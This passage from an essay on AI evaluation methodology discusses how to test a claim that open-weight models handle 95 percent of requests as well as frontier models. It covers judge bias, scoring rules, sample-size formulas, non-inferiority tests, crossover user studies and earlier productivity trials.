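Statisticians have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They recommend estimating a and b by having people grade a sample of the same kind of answers. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the same formula works when the judge picks the better of two answers.

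The correction is sensitive to errors in these estimates. If the judge passes 70 percent of inadequate answers instead of 60, the true coverage in the example is 87 percent, and if it passes 50 percent, the true coverage is 92 percent. With 100 adequate and 100 inadequate answers graded by hand, the coverage estimate is uncertain by at least five points either way, even if the judge then grades a million more answers. Confirming or refuting a figure of 95 percent with this judge would take a much larger hand-graded sample.

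A judge can also underestimate coverage. If true coverage is 95 percent, a judge that passes 90 percent of adequate answers and 30 percent of inadequate ones would measure it as 87 percent. When nearly all answers are adequate, even a slightly strict judge wrongly rejects more answers than it wrongly passes.

### Biases that researchers have measured

A judge as lenient as the one in the example is plausible. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students, then had the same models judge it. Human experts checked the feedback from six of the models. Most of the judges accepted more than 96 percent of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25 percent of the invalid ones.

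This is easy to miss in a judge's overall accuracy because only about 7.5 percent of the comments were invalid. A judge that approved everything would have agreed with the experts more than 92 percent of the time. Some judges were too strict instead. The largest error was 17.6 points, from a judge that rated 75.2 percent of one model's comments valid when the experts had found 92.8 percent valid.

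AI judges also tend to favor their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 positions on average, and the quality of the answers didn't explain the difference. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared twelve AI judges with human graders and found that the judges usually favored models from their own family as well.

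This makes the Stanford chat score harder to interpret, because one appendix names GPT-4o as the judge and another names Qwen3-235B. If Qwen3-235B was the judge, it was comparing other models' answers with its own, and the score for local models may be too low. A GPT-4o judge may have made the score too high, because GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI. The study gives no error rates for either judge, so nobody can correct the score. With the error rates from the earlier example, a reported 89 percent would mean a true score of 74 percent.

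A stronger judge helps but doesn't solve the problem. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that more accurate judges changed their verdict less often when the two answers swapped places, though the bias didn't disappear. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for twelve kinds of bias and found even strong judges highly susceptible to several.

Adding judges may not help much either, because they often make the same mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, one vote from a small Qwen model was right 46.3 percent of the time, and a majority of five votes was right 48.2 percent. Jain and colleagues had more success with a veto, rejecting a comment if at least four of the 14 judges objected. This cut the largest error to 2.8 points, but they needed human grades to choose the threshold of four.

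### How a new scoring rule reversed the order

Even without a biased judge, the scoring rule can decide which kind of model scores higher. CTI-REALM is a benchmark in which an agent reads a report about a cyberattack and writes a rule to detect similar attacks. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, October 2026) tested 19 open-weight and seven closed models on the benchmark's 50 tasks, and scored them by both the benchmark's own measures and new ones.

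At one stage, the agent has to identify the attackers' techniques. The benchmark gives credit for correct technique codes anywhere in the agent's output, including its reasoning, and doesn't penalise wrong ones, so an agent can gain points by mentioning many techniques. Garg and colleagues instead counted only the techniques the agent listed in the rule it submitted, and they penalised wrong ones. At another stage, the benchmark checks whether at least two of the agent's database searches returned something. Their measure instead checks whether the agent had tested the search it finally submitted.

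| Stage | Benchmark's score: open-weight | Benchmark's score: closed | New score: open-weight | New score: closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying techniques | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Running searches | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Final search | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

All scores are medians. The open-weight models led at the first two stages under the old scoring rules but trailed under the new ones, although the agents' work was the same. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra passed the old check on searches in only 52 percent of tasks because it ran few searches, but it tested its final search every time. The new measures are closer to what a security team needs, since the team will use the submitted rule and not the agent's notes. AI judges graded the techniques for the new score, but all three were open-weight models, so bias toward similar models is unlikely to explain the closed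 models' lead.

However, the choice between open-weight and closed models matters less to a buyer than the medians suggest. Three of the seven closed models are versions of GPT-5.6, which gained the most from the new rule on techniques, and the open-weight group includes some very small models. On every new measure, the best open-weight model scored within 0.04 of the best closed one.

The overall ranking also depended on how many messages the agents could use. The benchmark allows 70 per task, and an agent that runs out scores zero on that task even if it has completed several stages. DeepSeek V4 Flash ran out on 12 of the 50 tasks, and its overall score rose from 0.51 to 0.62 when it was allowed more messages. With a limit of 300, the open-weight GLM-5.3-flash came first with 0.74, ahead of Kimi K3 with 0.72 and the closed Grok 4.6 with 0.71. The 0.74 score combined an earlier run with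 second attempts at two tasks on which GLM-5.3-flash had run out of messages. In a run entirely at the higher limit, it scored 0.70, which would have put it third.

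## Benchmarks and user studies that could test a 95 percent claim

Garg and colleagues reversed the ranking of open-weight and closed models by scoring the same work differently. Anyone who wants to test the 95 percent claim should therefore settle the tasks, the standard and the setup before seeing any results. The test would require two studies. The first, a benchmark built from real requests, would measure how often an open-weight model's answers are good enough. The second, a blind user study, would measure whether people who rely on the model for weeks get as much done as they would with a frontier model.

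### Drawing requests from real logs

A research team could recruit several hundred adults through a nationally representative survey panel and ask for access to their chat histories. Software would then pick ten requests at random from each person's last three months, because people who look for typical requests by hand tend to choose short, clear ones. Taking the same number from each person keeps heavy users from dominating the sample, and the team can still reweight the results later by requests, working time or money.

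Some participants will refuse to share certain requests, probably those about health, money or legal trouble, where mistakes do the most harm. Missing requests can affect the result more than sampling error does. If participants withhold 5 percent of their requests and the model succeeds on 95 percent of the rest, its true coverage could be anywhere from about 90 to just over 95 percent. A partial solution is a program that sends each withheld request to both models, shows the answers only to the participant, and reports to the researchers only whether each answer was good enough.

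Each request should include the files that came with it. A model can't answer "Summarise this" without the document, and leaving such requests out of a benchmark would remove most of its tests of long documents and images.

Follow-up turns are harder to reuse. A message such as "shorter, and drop the second paragraph" responds to the original model's answer. The team can give each model the recorded conversation through that message and grade its next reply. This tests whether a model can continue a conversation, but not whether a better first answer would have made the follow-up unnecessary. So for a smaller sample of conversations, the original user should start over with each model, without knowing which is which.

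The requests have to stay private, both to protect the participants and to keep developers from training on them. But testing a closed model means sending the requests to its developer's servers. A contract can forbid the developer to keep them, and replacing a third of the set every three months limits the damage if the developer keeps them anyway. Replacement also helps detect contamination. If one model does much worse on the new requests and the others don't, it may have seen the old ones in training. A drop across every model probably means that people have started asking for harder things.

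### Fixing the model and its price

A family name can cover several models. GPT-5.6 has three variants, so *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) specifies that it tested gpt-5.6-terra. Even an exact name may not be enough to identify a closed model. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that closed products may contain hidden instructions, filters and search tools, and that developers change these products, sometimes without notice. On one test of recognising prime numbers, results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60 percent between their March and June 2023 versions.

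The team can store a copy of an open-weight model's weights and run exactly the same model a year later. For a closed model, it should record the version and the dates, run a small fixed set of requests every day to detect large changes, and save every answer. If the developer retires the model, the team can still compare new open-weight models' answers with the saved ones.

The two models should run in the same harness, with the same search and file tools, because otherwise a difference between harnesses could be mistaken for a difference between models. Comparing finished products, such as ChatGPT and an app built on an open-weight model, is also useful because those are what people use. Michaelov and colleagues explain that such a comparison can't show whether the model or the rest of the product made the difference.

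Some hosts run open-weight models badly, so the team could test the official weights on its own machines and then repeat the test on a cheap, popular host. If coverage is 95 percent on the team's machines and 90 percent on the host, the model itself meets the claim, but many of its users get lower coverage.

The benchmark also needs a price limit, because an open-weight model that makes six attempts at every task might reach 95 percent but cost too much to use. Token prices can't serve as the limit. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* notes that the cost of a task depends heavily on the prompt, the harness, how long the model thinks and how much earlier computation it can reuse. A limit per request, such as five cents, would be easier to interpret.

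Researchers sometimes lower a model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its answers vary, to reduce noise in their results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against this because it changes the model's behaviour and may not reduce the noise anyway. It is better to keep the settings that users get and run each request several times, which also measures how consistent the model is.

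### Grading the answers

An answer should count as a success only if the person who made the request accepts it and an expert finds no error that matters. Neither should know which model wrote it. AI judges could grade more answers if researchers correct for the judges' error rates.

Before comparing two models, the team should compare one with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by taking two samples of answers from the same model, so any difference between them must come from chance or from the method. If the judges prefer the first sample 60 percent of the time, the procedure is flawed.

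The same check shows how high relative coverage can go. A frontier model might succeed on a request once and fail on it the next time. If its two attempts differ in quality on 4 percent of requests, and each attempt is better half the time, the second is worse than the first on 2 percent. The model is then "no worse than itself" on only 98 percent of requests, so an open-weight model that scored 95 percent would be three points below the maximum.

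### How many requests it takes

For independent requests, the number needed to estimate a coverage of p to within a margin m is:

**n = z² × p × (1 − p) / m²**

If coverage is 95 percent, measuring it to within one percentage point at 95 percent confidence (z = 1.96) requires 1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.01², or about 1,825 requests. Measuring it to within two points requires about 456.

If a study estimates coverage at 95 percent with a margin of error of one percentage point, true coverage could be 94 or 96 percent, and a model at 94 fails 1.5 times as often as a model at 96. The team should also decide in advance which results would confirm or refute the claim. With 1,825 requests, a result of 96 percent would confirm that coverage is at least 95, since the interval would run from about 95.1 to 96.9. A result below about 94 would refute the claim, and anything in between would be inconclusive.

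Ten requests from one person tell the team less than ten from different people, because the same person tends to ask for similar things. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction, called the design effect. If each person contributes k requests and the correlation between results from the same person is ρ, the sample has to grow by a factor of:

**design effect = 1 + ρ × (k − 1)**

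With ten requests per person and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the required sample grows from 1,825 requests to 5,110. The 0.2 is a cautious assumption, since most such correlations are between 0 and 0.2. The table shows how these numbers change if the team takes more or fewer requests from each person.

| Requests per person | People needed | Total requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,825 | 1,825 |
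| 10 | 511 | 5,110 |
| 50 | 395 | About 19,700 |
| 100 | 380 | About 38,000 |

If the team collects ten requests from each person instead of one, it can recruit over 1,300 fewer people. Going from ten to a hundred reduces recruitment by only about 130 more people and multiplies the grading by seven, so ten is a reasonable compromise. A million graded chats may provide little more information than a few thousand if the million came from a few hundred people.

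Evaluators often skip this correction. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one, so the test needs roughly nine times as many questions as the naive formula suggests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites an estimate that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small. If so, a reported margin of error of one point should be 1.7 to 2.5 points.

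### Testing whether an open-weight model is no worse

Medical researchers use non-inferiority trials to test whether a cheaper or less invasive treatment is good enough to replace the usual one, a question much like the one about open-weight models. *How do we know a treatment is good enough?* describes how these trials work. Researchers first choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall at which the new treatment still counts as no worse. The new treatment passes if the data rule out a shortfall that big.

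Failing to find a significant difference between two models doesn't show that they perform equally well. If both models answer 100 requests and their results differ on six, with the frontier model better on five and the open-weight model better on one, the difference isn't statistically significant. But the 90 percent confidence interval runs from no difference to an eight-point shortfall for the open-weight model. Treating such a result as evidence of equality is a common mistake in medicine too. According to *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, a review of 88 reports that investigated or concluded equivalence found that 59 had based the claim on failing to find a significant difference.

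For a benchmark in which both models answer every request, the number of requests depends on how often their results split, meaning that one succeeds and the other fails. If s is the share of split pairs, M is the margin, and the models are in truth equally good, then:

**n = (z₁ + z₂)² × s / M²**

For a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, z₁ is 1.645. For 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of passing a model that is as good, z₂ is 0.84. With 6 percent of pairs split and a margin of two points, n is (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.06 / 0.02², or about 930. If each model had its own set of requests and both succeeded 95 percent of the time, the test would need nearly 1,500 requests per model.

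With 930 requests, about 56 pairs would split. If the frontier model won 31 of them and the open-weight model 25, the open-weight model would just pass, because the 90 percent interval for its shortfall would end slightly below two percentage points. At 32 to 24, it would fail. The result can therefore depend on one or two answers, which is a good reason to have several people grade the split pairs.

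The same test needs about 3,700 pairs instead of 930 if the open-weight model is truly one point worse, which is still within the margin. Both figures grow if each person contributes several requests. With ten requests per person and a within-person correlation of 0.2, 930 becomes about 2,600 and 3,700 becomes more than 10,000. The 5,110 requests needed for the absolute figure would be enough for the first but not the second.

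The team has to choose the margin before the test and justify it. If the frontier model fails on 3 percent of requests, a two-point margin would allow an open-weight model to fail on almost 5 percent. That may be fine for recipes but not for questions about medicines, so serious requests need a stricter margin and a separate, larger sample.

Free software such as *evalci* (2026) can calculate the sample size, but people can easily misuse general-purpose calculators. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example in which comparing models with 65 and 60 percent accuracy requires 1,028 questions. Applying a common adjustment for pairing to the output of any of three standard formulas or tools would give 515.

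Even large benchmarks can be too small to separate similar models. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, but Kotawala found that it could not reliably detect four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in its top ten. The number rose to six when Kotawala accounted for the similarity of questions within a subject.

When ten models are tested, the best one may pass by luck. The simplest remedy is to divide the allowed 5 percent chance of a false pass by ten, which raises the number of pairs needed from 930 to about 1,750.

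### A blind user study with a switch

A benchmark can't measure how users respond to a model's weaknesses. People may learn to avoid these, or waste an hour on a wrong answer that looked fine. A crossover trial, in which each person uses two models one after the other, could measure both effects.

The team would give everyone the same app, with the same name, tools and layout. Half of the participants, chosen at random, would start with an open-weight model and the other half with a frontier model. After four weeks, they would switch. The team would explain in the consent form that the model may change during the study, but wouldn't tell participants which one they had until the end.

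People may stop bringing harder tasks to a weaker model, which could keep their success rate high. To detect this, the study would ask participants to write down what they want to get done each day before they open the app, and later mark what they finished. The app would record time and retries. Participants would also all do a few of the same tasks, such as comparing two insurance offers, so that the team could compare their results directly.

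Experts would check a random sample of the finished work some weeks later, since someone other than the user may have to deal with a mistake. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found in data from 718 firms that AI agents increased coding productivity, but reviewers spent longer on the code and sent a larger share of it back for revision. A study that stopped when the programmer was satisfied would miss this extra review and revision.

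At the end, participants would say which four weeks they preferred and how much of their study payment they would give up to use that model for another month. A computer would then draw a price at random. A person who offered $12 would pay $8 for the preferred model if the price was $8, but would get the other model for free if the price was $15. Since the offer doesn't affect the price, people have no reason to exaggerate. If most of them offered nothing for the frontier model, that would be strong evidence that the open-weight model is good enough for them, at least as far as they can tell.

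The number of participants needed depends on how much the difference between the two periods varies from person to person. If that difference has a standard deviation of 10 points, the formula for paired tests, with 0.10² in place of s, gives about 155 people for a two-point margin. The team should recruit about 210 in case a quarter drop out. A small pilot could check the 10-point assumption.

### Practice, carry-over and guessing

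People get better with practice, so they will probably finish more tasks in the second month whichever model they have. Having half of them use the two models in the opposite order cancels this out. Suppose the frontier model completes 95 percent of tasks, the open-weight model completes 93 percent, and a month's practice adds two points. People who start with the open-weight model go from 93 to 97, and those who start with the frontier model stay at 95. The average across both groups is 94 for the open-weight model and 96 for the frontier model, which is the correct two-point difference. If everyone had started with the open-weight model, the difference would have appeared to be four points.

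This only works if people are in the same state at the switch whichever model they used first, and they may not be. Someone who starts with the frontier model can reuse the spreadsheets and templates it made in the second month, which helps the open-weight model. Someone who starts with the open-weight model may give up on some tasks and never try them with the frontier model. Both effects make the models look more alike than they are.

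In a drug trial, researchers can wait for the first drug to leave the body, but people who find a good template with one model can still reuse it after switching to the other. The team could exclude the first week after each switch and check whether the results depend on which model people used first. It could also compare only the first four weeks, before anyone switches models, but that would take roughly four times as many people if results from the two periods correlate at 0.5.

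Medical crossover trials often handle these problems poorly. *The Use and Reporting of the Cross-Over Study Design in Clinical Trials* found that 55 percent of 218 studies did not mention whether there was a gap between treatments, and only 19 percent measured which treatment participants preferred. In an office where colleagues share prompts and documents, the model one person uses could also affect another person's results. The team should then switch whole offices at once. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* lists what such a study has to report.

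Users need time to learn how a model behaves, even within a single test period. In *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people got better at spotting the system's problematic sentences as they gained experience with it. A one-day test would therefore exaggerate the harm from errors that users learn to spot. Participants who have used ChatGPT for years are also used to how it responds, which gives an OpenAI model an advantage in the first weeks.

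Some participants will guess which model they have from its tone or speed. The team should instruct both models not to name their developer, and ask participants for a guess and a reason at the end of each period. If 130 out of 200 guess correctly, when chance would give about 100, their reasons can help show whether the ratings are biased. A person who guessed from the number of mistakes has noticed a real difference, but one who recognised Claude's style may have rated it by reputation. Counts of fixed tasks completed and errors found by experts are less open to this bias than participants' ratings.

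### What earlier trials found

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, but the developers thought it had made them faster. A coverage study that simply asks people how much a model helped could therefore get misleading answers.

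The METR researchers who ran the trial worried that people would read it as evidence that AI tools are not useful in general (METR, 2025). The trial covered one kind of work by people who averaged five years of experience with the project. It provides no evidence about open-weight models.

A second trial by METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. Developers who had taken part before took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new ones took 4 percent less, but both intervals included no effect. Many developers by then didn't want to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent said they had kept some tasks out of the study for this reason. One finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR considers the results unreliable and the estimated time savings probably too low. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, complains that people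 nevertheless cite the trial as proof of an 18 percent boost.

An open-weight trial would have a milder form of this problem, because nobody would have to give up AI. But the people who depend most on a frontier model would still be the most likely to refuse to take part, and without them the trial would overstate how good open-weight models are. The team should record who declines and why.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) comes closer to the study needed here because it gave people different models. It randomly assigned over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use one of 13 models or none. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average, and experts graded the results from 0 to 7. Each year of model progress cut the time by about 8 percent. At that rate, a model four months behind the frontier would add less than a minute to a 26-minute task.

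The grades are even more favourable to weaker models. On analysis and writing tasks, the best models scored above 6 working alone, and the weakest about 3.3 to 3.7. But people who worked with a model scored about 4.35 whether it was weak or strong, so a better model would hardly change the quality of their work. They improved the weak models' drafts and made the strong models' drafts worse.

This evidence has limits. Participants earned a $15 bonus for a grade of 5 and nothing extra for a 6 or 7, so they had little reason to aim higher. They used a plain text chat with limited access to tools, which leaves out much of what newer models do well. An average grade also doesn't measure coverage, though Merali could get closer by counting the share of work that earned at least a 5 with each model.

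METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 found a far larger difference in speed on its eight-hour programming task. The two studies suggest that a short lag can be hard to notice on half-hour office tasks but easy to notice on a day of technical work, so a coverage trial has to report results for the two kinds of work separately.

Blind comparison platforms such as LM Arena have far more participants than any of these trials. A visitor types a prompt, reads two anonymous answers, and votes for one or calls a tie. The votes between an open-weight model and a frontier model could be used to calculate how often the open-weight model won or tied. That would be a form of relative coverage, but only on prompts that visitors chose, often to test the models. People who see two answers side by side also notice differences they wouldn't be aware of if they saw only one. And they vote before using either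 answer, so the votes don't reflect errors discovered later.

The Remote Labor Index shows how to test AI on real work without using anyone's chat logs. According to The Decoder, its 240 projects came from 358 verified freelancers. A coverage study could similarly buy finished everyday tasks, such as a completed form or a translated letter, from people willing to sell them. But 240 tasks would be too few to test the 95 percent claim, because even if they were independent, a 95 percent result would have a margin of error of nearly three points either way.

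### Who would pay, and how long the result would last

Most of the budget would go to paying graders and study participants. If two models each answer 5,110 requests, experts would have 10,220 answers to grade. If each answer takes ten minutes and experts earn $60 an hour, grading would cost about $102,000. Paying participants and running the user study might bring the total to a few hundred thousand dollars, a small fraction of the $25 billion a year that Nagle and Yue think buyers could save.

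AI companies could easily afford this, but they have a stake in the answer. A foundation, a government or a group of large buyers would be a better funder. Merali had a grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and registered the experiment publicly in advance, which makes it harder to drop an unwelcome result. Participants' pay matters too. METR thinks cutting it from $150 to $50 an hour contributed to the selection problem in its second trial.

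Results would age quickly. The top score on the Remote Labor Index, for example, more than doubled between July and November. An eight-week trial with two months of recruitment and two of grading would take half a year, and both models would be out of date by the end.

The absolute coverage figure would stay valid longer than the relative one, but it would need updating once people's requests change or the model's knowledge becomes outdated. The team could publish benchmark results every three months and repeat the slower user study once a year, mainly to check whether benchmark scores still predict outcomes for users.

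### A checklist for a headline percentage

Until someone runs such studies, readers can ask a few questions about any figure they come across:

- Is it a share of tasks, or of something else, such as tokens, spending or a frontier model's test score?
- Is it a measurement or a forecast, and does the person quoting it sell something that depends on it?
- Whose tasks are they, and did someone choose them before seeing the results?
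- Does each request count equally, or each person, token or dollar?
- Who decided that an answer was good enough, and would they have noticed a hidden error?
- If the comparison is with a frontier model, which one was it, and how often did that model succeed?
- Which version of the open-weight model was it, on what host, with what tools and at what price?
- How many different people did the requests come from, and how large is the margin of error?
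- When did the test take place, and which models have come out since?
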